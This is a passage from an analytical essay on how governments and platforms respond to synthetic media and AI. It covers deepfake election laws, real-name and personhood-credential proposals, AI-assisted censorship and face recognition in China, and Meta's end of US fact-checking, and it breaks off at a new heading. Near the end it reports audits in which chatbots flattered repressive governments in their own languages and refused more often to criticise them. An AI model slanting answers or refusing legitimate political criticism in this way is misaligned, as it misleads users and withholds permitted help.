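Nobody has used the procedure, although the law was in force throughout the campaign for the January 2024 presidential election. The Central Election Commission must receive a copy of every removal request, and it had received none by May 2026, according to Lin (2026), *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*. Press coverage confirmed in late September that this was still true.

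Lin blames the law's design. It protects only candidates, prospective candidates and the parties to a recall vote, and it applies only from the official election notice, typically 40 to 120 days before the vote. A fabricated recording of the presidential candidate Ko Wen-je circulated in August 2023, before that period began. The police may also be unable to confirm conclusively that a video is fake, as happened in 2023 with one that seemed to show the vice premier, Cheng Wen-tsan, entering a hotel room with a woman.

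Lin wants a stronger law, but the lack of requests doesn't show that one is needed. Candidates may have found it quicker to deny a fake publicly or complain directly to a platform.

A narrow election law also does not stop officials from using other laws. In July 2026 Wei Chun-yu, a satirist linked to the opposition Kuomintang, posted a video that imitated President Lai Ching-te's voice and had him introduce himself as benzopyrene, a carcinogen found in cooking oil. Few viewers can have taken it for a real statement by the president. Wei says that police came to his home within two days and asked whether he would take it down. The police say they only wanted to verify facts. The Interior Ministry said the video, which is still online, might amount to forgery, defamation and a breach of personal-data law.

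### Canada and the American states

Canada's Strong and Free Elections Act, which became law in June 2026, bans making or distributing an imitation of a political figure's voice or image if the intent is to mislead and people are likely to mistake it for the real person (Riehl, 2026, *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures*). The ban covers imitations of candidates, party leaders and the chief electoral officer, among others. The previous law dealt with people who falsely claimed to be a candidate, so it didn't cover someone who made a video of a candidate saying things the candidate never said.

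Parody and satire are a defence, and someone who believes a fake is real has no intent to mislead by sharing it. But a defence may help only after an accusation, so a Canadian satirist could still face an investigation like Wei's.

Officials had warned a parliamentary committee that deepfakes were likely to affect the next election. Livernoche and colleagues' study of the 2025 campaign found that politically harmful synthetic posts drew only 0.1% of views on X, so the Act seems to respond more to expected harm than to measured harm. The study did not cover Facebook, where many fake videos of Prime Minister Mark Carney have appeared, including one that appeared to show him calling for a ban on cars.

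By April 2026, 31 US states had laws on political deepfakes, according to a Ballotpedia count reported in KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026). More than half restrict deepfakes only for a set number of days before an election, and most exempt material that carries a disclosure. Courts have struck down some state laws, including two in California.

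The disclosure exemption lets political parties use deepfakes. In 2026 the Senate Republicans' official X account posted a video of an AI-generated James Talarico reading old tweets that the real Talarico had written but never read on camera. Viewers would learn from a disclosure that the performance was fake, but not whether the video represented Talarico fairly.

### How the cases compare

| Measure | Role of synthetic media | Who can review it | When it ends |
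|---|---|---|---|
| Romania's annulment | Marginal | Nobody, since the ruling was final | The rerun took place in May 2025 |
| Brazil's court rules | Little in 2022, central in 2024 | Supreme Court, with some of the same judges | No end date |
| Taiwan's Article 51-3 | Central, but in anticipation | Police verify the fake before removal | Applies only during election periods |
| Canada's 2026 Act | Central, but largely in anticipation | Courts | No end date |
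| US state laws | Central | Courts | Often apply only shortly before a vote |

The most drastic measures, Romania's annulment and Brazil's 2022 resolution, had little to do with synthetic media. Lawmakers who targeted deepfakes mostly wrote narrow rules with exemptions. The main exception is Brazil's 2024 ban, which came from a court that already had broad powers over false content. These cases are few, but they count against the idea that deepfakes are the main reason democracies take extraordinary measures during elections.

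Schroeder and colleagues describe a scenario in which a swarm of AI agents spreads so much doubt that the public accepts a postponed election. Romania came close to one part of this scenario when a court, relying on government intelligence, cancelled a vote over fears of coordinated accounts. But the accounts seem to have belonged largely to real people, and there is no sign that the public had demanded the cancellation.

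The rerun ended the annulment, but the court's interpretation of its own powers still stands. The court can still examine a presidential election without a complaint, and it has now treated a candidate's use of AI as one of the grounds for annulling one. A future court could apply that precedent to a campaign that depended on deepfakes, or to one that a government only claimed had depended on them.

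## Identity checks for people who post online

Romanian officials worried less about the content of the TikTok videos than about who was behind them. AI makes this worry more reasonable. If one operator runs a thousand personas, as in the swarms Schroeder and colleagues describe, each post can be harmless or even accurate, and a moderator who reads them one at a time will find nothing to remove. A platform could stop the operator from posing as a crowd by checking that each account belongs to a different person, without deciding whether any post is true.

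If an identity check leaves a record that connects accounts with names, officials can find out who wrote a post, even years later. People who know this may keep quiet, even if every post stays up. EU DisinfoLab reported in March 2026 that the US Department of Homeland Security had sent technology companies hundreds of administrative subpoenas, which need no judge's approval in advance, to identify accounts that criticized or tracked immigration agents. The department said it was protecting officers. In Germany, where insulting a politician can be a crime, DW reports that some prosecutors thought the nickname "lying Fritz" could undermine Chancellor Friedrich Merz's integrity, while others decided that "Pinocchio" was free speech. A critic who can't predict which view a prosecutor will take has good reason to want a pseudonym.

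### What Sánchez, Macron and Merz proposed

Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that platforms should have to link every account to a European digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official credentials. According to La Moncloa's *55th World Economic Forum in Davos* (2025), the Spanish government's own report of the speech, people could still post under pseudonyms, but the authorities could identify the person behind a pseudonym if there was a crime. Biometric Update's *Link EU digital ID wallet to social media accounts to end anonymity* reports that Sánchez compared anonymous posting to driving without a licence. He argued that anonymity protects the worst users and helps bots operate, and that linking accounts to the wallet could also help keep children away from harmful content.

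At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron said platforms should make sure there is "one single person with one account" and should block accounts that AI systems or large organizations run, according to a transcript, *Emmanuel Macron Remarks at MSC 2026*. He argued separately for banning under-15s from social media, mainly to protect their health and education. He did not ask in that speech that people post under their real names, and Azernews quotes him elsewhere calling anonymity "highly sensitive" and suggesting that judges should oversee any exceptions to it.

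Merz went further than either. Also in February 2026, he said that people who criticize society or the country should do so under their real names, according to heise online's *Demolition ball for freedom of speech*. His main reason was civility. He did cite artificially generated news and films that month, but as a reason to limit children's access to social media, according to Reuters' *Germany's Merz joins calls for social media limits for children* (2026). Unlike Merz, some of his Bavarian allies linked real names to AI, calling them the only weapon against troll factories and AI-driven disinformation.

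These politicians often treat three problems as one, though each requires different information about users. To stop one operator from posing as a crowd, a platform needs to know that each account belongs to a different person, but not who that person is. To keep children out, it needs to know only whether a user is old enough. Only punishing abuse requires a name, and only the suspect's. A rule that gives the authorities everyone's name can serve all three purposes, but it collects much more information than the first two require.

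Real names may not do much about abuse either. heise online cites a Swiss study in which 5% of users wrote 78% of hateful comments, and a 2021 Twitter analysis in which 99% of the people who posted hate messages were already identifiable. Twitter could identify these people, but they didn't necessarily post under their own names. The Twitter figure therefore shows that police could have traced them, but it doesn't show that displaying real names publicly makes no difference.

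German conservatives also wanted people to use their real names online before generative AI was an issue. In June 2019 Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, then the leader of Merz's party, said "I want to know who's behind those comments" (Fortune, 2019). AI has given new arguments to Germans who already supported the policy, as the government-led account predicts. Macron's proposal does not fit the public-led account well either, because he was responding to foreign interference and there is no sign that French voters had asked for the proposal.

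### What has become law

None of the three proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026. Germany has instead moved towards identifying particular suspects. On 7 October its cabinet approved a bill against "digital violence", which parliament has yet to pass. The bill would make it a crime to run an account in another person's name if it could seriously harm that person's reputation (Koever (2026), *Fake-Accounts und Vergewaltigungsvideos sollen strafbar werden*). Platforms would also have to disclose users' real names faster, and judges could order them to block accounts, according to heise online's *Gesetz gegen „digitale Gewalt“* (2026). The Australian state of Victoria has similarly proposed letting a tribunal order platforms to identify anonymous users in vilification cases (Stan (2026), *Victoria proposes forcing social media platforms to unmask anonymous accounts*). Both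 approaches start with a complaint about a particular account and need no register of everyone who posts.

Identity checks have advanced faster where the stated aim is to protect children. In October 2026, two US appeals courts allowed Florida and Georgia to start enforcing laws that keep young people off social media (Mullin, 2026, *Two States Can Now Restrict Social Media Access*). From January 2027, platforms in New York and California will have to confirm that users are adults before showing them algorithmic feeds or sending late-night notifications. *Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms* (2026) explains that in New York, a platform that accepts government ID must generally offer another method too, and that people who refuse every check can still use the site without those features.

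Age checks also leave records. New York platforms must delete the evidence of age or strip it of identifying details, but must keep the date, method and result of each check for five years, linked to the account. *紐約與加州的社群平台年齡確認規則與資料保管* (2026), the Chinese edition of the same digest, also describes a breach at IDScan, an American firm that scans documents for businesses such as car rental companies. A seller claimed to have more than 153 million driving licences. IDScan's work was separate from social media checks, but a platform that hires a firm to scan licences takes on the same risk.

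### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea, a democracy with independent courts, tried compulsory identification. From July 2007, people had to verify their identity before posting on the largest portals and news sites, usually with their national ID number. In 2009 the government extended the rule to all sites with more than 100,000 daily visitors. Users could still post under a pseudonym, so the rule resembled Sánchez's proposal more than Merz's. The government mainly wanted to reduce abuse, after a series of online harassment cases had shocked the public.

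The measured effect was small. Figures from the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, put malicious comments at 13.9% of all comments in 2007 and 13.0% in 2008. That is a relative fall of

0.9 / 13.9 ≈ 6.5%.

The rule was already in force for half of 2007, so the comparison may miss part of its effect. Other changes between the two years could also explain such a small difference. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho, Kim and Acquisti, 2012) examined comments directly and found that uninhibited language fell overall, though not in every group of users. The evidence suggests that identification discouraged some abuse but did not come close to ending it.

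The harms were easier to see. In July 2011, when South Korea had about 50 million people, hackers took the personal data of about 35 million users from SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The data included names and encrypted registration numbers, which people could not easily change. Korean sites had been collecting these numbers before 2007, so the rule did not cause the whole loss, but it gave sites a legal reason to keep identity data.

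Some users and companies also avoided the rule. In 2009 Google turned off uploads and comments for YouTube's South Korean setting rather than verify users, who could get them back by choosing another country. Those who stayed on Korean sites were easier to trace. In 2010 somebody posted a clip in which the figure skater Kim Yuna seemed to dodge a hug from the culture minister. The minister filed a criminal complaint for defamation, and the portal Naver gave the police the user's details without a warrant before the minister withdrew the complaint.

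In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. It found no clear evidence that illegal posts had fallen meaningfully and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. The rule also shut out foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no registration number, discouraged lawful speech, and exposed personal data to theft. The judges noted that the authorities could already trace offenders through internet addresses and punish them afterwards. In January 2021 the court also struck down a separate real-name rule that applied to news sites during election campaigns.

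South Korea's experience with its real-name rule is strong evidence against using real names to prevent abuse, but weaker evidence about bots, which were not the rule's main target. In one relevant episode, the National Intelligence Service, South Korea's spy agency, hired teams of civilians to post in support of the government between 2009 and 2012, much of that time while the rule was in force. An organization with enough money can recruit real people, and a state that holds the identity records has little reason to expose its own operation.

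### China's internet identity system

China has required platforms to collect users' real identities for years, including under its 2017 Cybersecurity Law. Most users meet the requirement with a phone number, which they must register with an identity document. Rules for a national internet identity system took effect in July 2025. A person submits an identity document and a face scan through an app linked to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and receives an "internet number" and a digital certificate. The platform can then confirm that the user is a verified person without seeing a name or document.

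Officials say this protects personal data because companies will hold less of it, and companies probably will hold less. South Korea's sites could not have lost 35 million people's details if they had never stored them. But the police ministry can still connect the number to a name, and it gains a single identifier for a person's accounts on every participating service. When the government published a draft in 2024, the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan wrote a Weibo post, which soon disappeared, comparing the system to installing a monitor on everyone's online behaviour.

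The rules make the system voluntary, but people who register with a platform another way must still give their real identity, so they can choose who checks it but can't post anonymously. The rules mainly address concerns about fraud and leaked data, and the duty to register is much older than AI personas.

### Proving personhood without giving a name

A platform can tell two people apart without learning their names, so it need not adopt the digital identity system that Tidmarsh, in *The Spectator*, calls the only way to end fake accounts. Under that system, people must prove who they are before posting. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a credential that proves its holder is a real person. Each issuer should give a person at most one, and nobody should be able to use it to trace what the holder does or to match the holder's accounts on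 different sites, even if sites and issuers share their data.

Cryptographers have known how to build the parts for decades. One version works like this:

1. Ana's phone generates a long random number, *s*, and keeps it secret.
2. Ana visits an issuer, such as a passport office or a bank, and shows that she is a real person who has not enrolled before.
3. The phone sends the issuer a sealed version of *s*. The issuer signs it without being able to read it, so its records show that Ana has a credential but not which number it contains.
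4. When Ana joins a site, the phone combines *s* with the site's name to calculate a pseudonym, *p* = *F*(*s*, site). *F* is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.
5. The phone sends *p* with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a statement is true which discloses nothing else. It shows that *p* comes from a number the issuer has signed, but doesn't reveal *s* or the signature.
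6. The site checks whether it already has an account with the same *p*. If it does, Ana is trying to open a second one.

Ana's secret always produces the same pseudonym on a given site, so she can't pose as several people there. It produces a different pseudonym on another site, and the two sites can't link the pseudonyms to each other.

The third step matters most for privacy. If the issuer knew everyone's secret, it could find out who was behind any pseudonym by running *F* for each citizen until a result matched. An ordinary computer could do this in minutes for a country of 60 million people, and the system would look the same to Ana.

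A strict limit of one account would be hard on people with good reasons for having several, such as a doctor who keeps a professional account separate from one about her own illness. The phone could instead calculate *F*(*s*, site, *i*), with *i* running from 1 to 5, to give each person up to five unconnected accounts on each site. An operator who wanted 10,000 personas on a site would then need the credentials of 2,000 people.

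### Resale, exclusion and linkage

Those 2,000 people might be willing to sell their credentials. In 2023 traders in China were offering credentials from World, a company that scans people's irises to prove they are unique, for around $30 or less. Many came from people in poorer countries. At $30 each, 2,000 credentials would cost $60,000, a serious expense for a prankster but a small one for an intelligence service. Issuers can raise the price by making credentials expire and asking holders to renew in person, but this also inconveniences honest users.

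A credential also can't show that a person wrote a post. Ana can let an AI agent use her account all day, so Macron's ban on accounts run by AI would need another means of enforcement. The credential does limit how many separate people an operator can pretend to be.

People without documents are the most likely to be left out. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official identification, and others have papers but no suitable phone. Bans also become more serious, because someone who can't open another account on a site may lose access to it for life. A government that issues credentials and can cancel them could shut a critic out of every site that requires one, without knowing anything the critic had posted. Having several independent issuers would make this harder, but it would also let one person collect several credentials and use them to run more false personas.

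The cryptography in an anonymous credential protects only the information that passes through it. A platform that accepts the credential and then asks for a phone number can still find out who the user is. Internet addresses, payments and writing style can also identify her. If a site has to contact the issuer each time it checks that a credential is still valid, the issuer can learn which site she is visiting.

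### Which designs avoid a register of speakers

| Design | Limits mass accounts | Who can connect posts with a name |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed real names | Yes, if platforms check documents | Everybody |
| Sánchez's registered pseudonyms | Yes, if platforms cap accounts per person | Public authorities, in case of a crime |
| China's internet number | Yes, if platforms cap accounts per number | The police ministry |
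| Anonymous proof of age | No | Nobody, through the proof |
| Identification by tribunal order | No | The platform, if it holds the details, and whoever obtains an order |
| Personhood credential | Yes, apart from resale | Nobody, through the credential |

The European wallet could fit more than one of these rows. A 2024 EU regulation requires member states to offer a wallet around the end of 2026, and very large platforms to accept it from users who choose to log in with it. The regulation also makes using the wallet voluntary and protects the use of pseudonyms. According to heise online, the German Social Democrats want people to be able to use the wallet from 2027 to show a platform that they are a "real person" without revealing their whole identity to everyone. Whether their identity is also hidden from the state depends on the cryptography. In *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital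 Identity's ARF*, Baum, Blazy, Camenisch and colleagues (2024) warned that the signatures planned for the wallet would let sites and issuers link a person's activity if they compared records, and recommended anonymous credentials instead.

Better tools are available. The EU's age-verification scheme uses zero-knowledge proofs, and in 2025 Google released free software that can add them to existing digital IDs. But proof of age alone would not stop bots, because one adult could use it to open any number of accounts. The wallet would also need the site-specific pseudonyms described above.

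A personhood credential is the only design in the table that deals with mass accounts without giving anyone a list of who said what. It does so only if the user's phone creates the secret, the issuer never sees it, and platforms don't collect names by other means. I would also keep it optional. A platform could let anybody post but count only verified people when it displays likes or decides what is trending. That would reduce the reward for running a thousand personas while still letting an undocumented migrant or a whistleblower post without verification.

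This design does not help Merz and Sánchez find people who commit crimes online. A credential that lets the police identify an abuser also lets them identify a critic, and only the law restricts which of them the police may look for. In *Eine Klarnamenpflicht schadet der Demokratie*, Reuter (2026) makes this objection about Germany, where some members of the government already want to make the voluntary wallet compulsory and the far-right AfD is close to becoming the largest party. A later government could change the law on who may search a register, but it would have nothing to search if the system had never created one.

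## How AI lowers the cost of censorship and surveillance

A government that knows who is behind every account still has to find the posts it objects to. This used to require people, whom the government had to recruit, train, pay and trust. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, and that human reviewers alone could not keep up with what those users wrote.

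Cheaper censorship and surveillance could make it easier for governments to respond to public fear with central control, because a measure that once required thousands of staff may now require only a contract. Lower costs also help governments that want control regardless of whether the public is afraid.

### From a post to an arrest

Suppose a worker in a Chinese city films a protest over unpaid wages and posts the video. Automated control of that video would have five stages: collection, classification, linking the post to people, ranking or removal, and enforcement.

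Collecting video takes little effort because the platform already has it. AI turns the speech and images into searchable data, which once required a person to watch and listen. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes Tencent software that checks text, images, audio and video. The software can also scan group messages, nicknames and personal signatures in workplace chat programs.

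AI classifiers can decide whether a video or post breaks a censor's rules. A list of banned words misses complaints that use none of them, so human censors had to read many posts themselves. A language model can catch such complaints because it can judge what a sentence means. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes a database of 133,000 examples for a model that flags sensitive posts. The examples include a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against police who extort money from entrepreneurs.

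The police may also want to know who was involved. China's registration rules already link the account to a person. Face recognition can identify other people in the video, even if they posted nothing, and it replaces officers who compared photographs and questioned witnesses. Ryan and colleagues cite a 2020 police newspaper report that a system in Hangzhou matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

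The platform can delete the video, or leave it up but show it to hardly anyone, which the author may never notice. Software can also block private messages. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a WeChat user who then joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality. The message appeared on the user's computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

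Enforcement depends most on people, since somebody has to make the arrest, but AI can speed up the paperwork. A system for prosecutors in Anhui province reportedly cut case review time by 50% to 70%, although it handles theft, injury and driving offences, not speech.

Chinese law makes platforms police their own users, so Tencent and Baidu sell their censorship tools to smaller platforms that could not afford to develop them.

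### A billion posts

A classifier that sounds accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose that people write one billion posts in a day and that 0.1% of them, or one million, break the rules. The classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

prohibited posts flagged: 1,000,000 × 0.95 = 950,000

permitted posts flagged: 999,000,000 × 0.01 = 9,990,000

share of flagged posts that are prohibited: 950,000 / 10,940,000 ≈ 8.7%.

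More than nine in ten of the 10.9 million flagged posts broke no rule. Permitted posts outnumber prohibited ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate wrongly flags millions of permitted posts.

In a democracy, each mistaken removal restricts somebody's lawful speech, and the author may have a right to an explanation and an appeal. If only one in a hundred of these authors appealed, there would be about 100,000 appeals a day. An authoritarian government can ignore them. It has caught 95% of the prohibited posts, and people who lose a harmless post may be more careful next time. Deleting too much does irritate people and hide complaints about local officials that the central government might want to see. But such a government may worry more about the 50,000 prohibited posts it missed than about the 9.99 million permitted posts it removed by mistake.

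Even with this many mistakes, the classifier saves a lot of labour. If one reviewer can check 1,000 posts a day, checking all one billion would take a million reviewers, while checking only the flagged posts would take about 11,000. In a sample of 100 Chinese job advertisements from 2025, Ryan and colleagues found that the most common salary range for content reviewers was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. At the midpoint of that range, the monthly wage bill would fall from about $630 million to $7 million.

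A second model could remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, it would also flag 902,500 of the prohibited posts but only 99,900 of the permitted ones, so about 90% of the posts flagged twice would be prohibited. The improvement would be smaller in practice because real models tend to misclassify the same posts, such as sarcastic jokes. Better classifiers weaken the objection that automated censorship makes too many mistakes, but not the objection that the government chose what to prohibit.

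### Face recognition after unrest

The best evidence that AI helps a government keep control predates chatbots. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019, which included about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and face-recognition firms.

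They first tested whether unrest led local governments to buy more face-recognition technology. They compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time, adjusting for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, face-recognition contracts rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on the published averages, that is about 0.7 more contracts than the usual 1.7 per quarter. But one standard deviation of unrest is about 18 incidents, and the average prefecture had 2.4 per quarter, so a single small protest would have made little difference.

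Places with more unrest might have bought more for other reasons, such as rapid growth. Beraja and colleagues therefore also used the weather, which affects whether people protest but should not otherwise affect what the police buy. They isolated the part of local unrest that they could predict from local weather and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. This gave a larger estimate, of about 0.35 to 0.38. However, the method divides the data at random, and the median estimate over 100 random divisions was 0.24. Unrest seems to have led to purchases, but the estimates of 0.35 to 0.38 probably overstate the effect.

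One test of whether the purchases reduced unrest used weather that usually brings protesters out. Such weather led to less unrest where the police had already built up more face-recognition technology. An extra standard deviation of the technology cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by about half when the police had also built up their stock of cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. Police forces that bought face recognition also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks.

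The evidence that face recognition suppressed unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest led to purchases. Prefectures can't control the weather that affects unrest, but they chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought more may also have tightened control in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked several alternative explanations, including police hiring and officials' career prospects, and none explained the result. In some versions of the analysis, though, the estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues also do not think AI is the main source of China's political stability.

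The local governments were responding to protests, not misinformation, so the study is evidence of what surveillance does for a government that already wants control. Their police contracts may also have helped other governments get the technology. Firms produced about 49% more software within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, and they were more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contracts were with other public bodies.

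### What language models have added

Language models have not replaced China's human censors. Employers in Ryan and colleagues' sample still wanted reviewers with "political acumen", and people still handle satire and coded speech at Baidu. Reviewers also report the software's mistakes to engineers, which helps automate their own work. Ryan and colleagues expect that fewer reviewers will be needed over time.

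Law thinks it is unclear whether AI has saved much money overall. He cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military spending of 1,190 billion. The estimate predates modern language models, so it can't show how much these models have saved.

Chatbots also give the authorities more to censor. Under a 2025 national standard, Chinese companies must test their models with at least 2,000 questions that cover 31 categories of risk. They must also exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the information is "illegal or undesirable". Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as its developer wants, are too unreliable to satisfy China's rules. Companies are still trying to comply, and research by Alex Colville of the China Media Project,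 cited in Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), suggests that censorship in Chinese models tightened within a few months.

AI could extend censorship to languages that few censors can read. Companies have little commercial reason to build good models for Uyghur or Tibetan, so the Chinese state is supporting their development to monitor what people say in those languages. An Ethnic Unity Law that took effect in mid-2026 gives the state more to monitor, even forbidding parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI can realistically supply the labour to enforce it. If they are right, governments can now pass laws that would once have been too expensive to enforce.

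China also exports its systems. Law discusses leaked documents describing exported software that flags "suspicious" users and internet traffic for human analysts to review. Many governments still rely on cruder methods that don't require AI. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026) reports that authoritarian governments have stepped up their efforts to cut people off from the global internet.

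Censorship can affect American chatbots that no foreign government controls. Fortune (2026) reports an audit in which answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 84% of the time for GPT-4o. A second audit covered 37 countries and found that models tended to describe those with less press freedom more flatteringly in their main language than in English. A likely reason is that models learn a language from what people publish in it, and state media publish a great deal. Constantin (2026), in *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*, reports that the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds, found leading models twice as likely to refuse to criticise a government if it was repressive. This costs the governments nothing extra, though none of these findings shows that they intended it.

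### Britain after the Southport attack

On 29 July 2024 an attacker killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. False posts claimed that he was a Muslim asylum seeker. The next day rioters fought the police in the town and injured about 50 officers. The violence spread to more than a dozen towns and cities. Computer Weekly reports that rioters there targeted mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers. On 1 August the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced "wider deployment of facial recognition technology".

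False claims, disorder and new surveillance came in the order the causal claim predicts, but in *Prime Minister Keir Starmer's statement in Downing Street*, Starmer justified the surveillance by saying that the rioters moved "from community to community" and the police had to be able to do the same. He compared the plan to police restrictions on football hooligans' movements. He dealt with social media separately, warning the companies that whipping up violence online was also a crime.

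The written announcement was more cautious than the speech. According to *Prime Minister launches new clamp down on criminal and violent disorder*, a new national programme would "consider" how to use face recognition, which some police forces already used, more widely. The announcement mentions disinformation only once, when a police chief urges public figures to call it out.

Misinformation therefore probably influenced the decision only by helping to cause the riots. Nothing suggests that ministers chose face recognition because people could not tell what was true, and cameras at railway stations do not stop people from posting false claims. Riots over some other grievance would have supported the same argument for face recognition. Starmer said that the response would cover all violent disorder, "whatever the apparent cause or motivation". The rumour did not depend on AI either, since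 anyone could have typed it.

The violence was real, so the government did not need to exaggerate a threat. But cameras can stay for years after riots that last only days or weeks, and they can scan people at lawful protests. On 9 August more than two dozen organizations asked Starmer to drop the plan. Statewatch's *UK* (2024) quotes their warning that it would make the country "an outlier in the democratic world", and ARTICLE 19 reports their view that it would not make Britain safer. British courts can review how the police use surveillance, so the plan does not meet the definition of authoritarian control. Even so, Southport suggests that a false claim can lead to more surveillance by provoking violence, without a general collapse of trust in evidence.

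### Whether rulers still need people

AI could also make authoritarian control harder to undo. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve human interests largely because they depend on human cooperation. Even a dictator needs officials, taxpayers and soldiers, and any of them can refuse. Police officers may not want to attack a crowd that includes their neighbours, and an army that a ruler has mistreated can stand aside during a revolution. If AI did the monitoring, the office work and eventually the fighting, and also generated the tax revenue, refusing would have much less effect. The paper compares such a state with one that lives on oil money and so has less need to listen to its citizens.

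Having fewer staff also makes secrets easier to keep. Suppose that a government employs 10,000 censors and each has a 0.01% chance of leaking their instructions in a given year. The chance that nobody does is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

With 500 censors, it is 95%. But an automated system needs its examples in one place, so a single leak can reveal a great deal, as the leaked database of 133,000 examples did.

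No government has replaced enough censors and police with AI to test the full argument. China still advertises for censors, and the police forces that bought face recognition reduced their hiring but did not stop it. AI also may not make a ruler as secure as the argument implies, because it makes mistakes, people evade it, and the officials who use it have their own interests.

Mistakes by surveillance software protect people less than they might hope. Police in Xinjiang used software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to help with the mass surveillance and arrest of Uyghurs. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions wrongly classed some people as high risk, but the police had orders to follow the system without question. Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024, so a suspect has little chance of correcting such an error at trial. Mistakes hurt the ruler mainly when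 they hide real opponents or waste police time.

Evasion is a more serious obstacle. Law describes an "authoritarian data problem", in which people who fear punishment write less openly, leaving censors fewer examples of dissent for training their AI. People also invent puns and code words faster than engineers can collect them. Protesters against China's COVID-19 rules held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words to ban. Adding posts from foreign platforms to the training data helps only partly, because dissidents write differently there.

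Law, a Hong Kong dissident, concludes that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read". *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) also argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression. But Law probably underestimates current language models, which can often work out an unfamiliar joke from its context. If a code is obscure enough to defeat the software, many of the people it is meant to reach won't understand it either.

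Officials' interests can strengthen or weaken automated control. In Shanghai, a prosecutor who wants to drop a case that the model recommends prosecuting has to explain why and complete an approval form. Many will find it easier to follow the recommendation, so software can take away officials' discretion well before it replaces them. But officials and platforms also influence the data that the software learns from. A mayor whose promotion depends on calm has a reason to under-report protests, and a platform that fears punishment will delete too much. A model trained on their records will give the ruler a false picture of public opinion.

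A ruler who needs fewer police would depend more on the people who build and run the AI systems. By October 2024, 89 Chinese judicial bodies were using a language model from one company, iFlyTek. A few hundred engineers are easier to pay and watch than a million officers, but each could do more damage. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI officials to be more obedient than human ones if somebody first succeeds in controlling them, because they would not build up power of their own or defy orders out of conscience.

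## How platforms changed their controls

Platforms can tighten moderation without waiting for a law, so if synthetic media lead to central control, platforms should be among the first to show it. Since 2025, Meta has followed X in giving up much of its role in judging whether posts in the United States are true, but both companies, along with YouTube and TikTok, have done more to identify AI-generated content.

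### Meta ends fact-checking in the United States

In 2016, Meta began paying independent organizations to check claims on Facebook. PolitiFact, one of its American partners, explains that Meta flagged suspicious posts to the fact-checkers, who chose which claims to investigate and rated their accuracy. If they found a post false or misleading, Meta, which decided the penalties, showed it to fewer people.

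On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. He said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and that Meta removed too many harmless posts by mistake. Users would write and rate corrections instead, as they already did on X. Meta also dropped some restrictions on posts about immigration and gender.

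Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency, had threatened Zuckerberg with prison. When a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to those threats, Trump answered "Probably", according to OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025). Trump's guess doesn't establish the motive, and Zuckerberg's complaint about mistaken removals was plausible, but neither explanation has much to do with synthetic media. Most Americans still wanted technology companies to restrict false information, so Meta wasn't following public opinion either.

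*Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that Meta's American users had produced more than 50,000 published Community Notes by September 2026. A note does not reduce a post's reach. Meta had also begun testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, where it kept professional fact-checking during the test and did not yet show the notes publicly. *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Oversight Board urged Meta to keep fact-checkers alongside notes.

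Meta says it puts notes on twice as many American posts a day as it used to label with fact-checks. Mündges compares roughly 90 notes a day in the United States with the 49.34 million items that carried a fact-check label in the EU in 2025, or about 135,000 a day. Both claims could be true if Meta's American figure leaves out copies of the same post. Software can apply one fact-check to every copy of a false post, but users have to write and approve a separate note for each copy. This puts notes at a disadvantage against AI spam, which often repeats the same story across hundreds of pages.

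### Stricter rules on AI content

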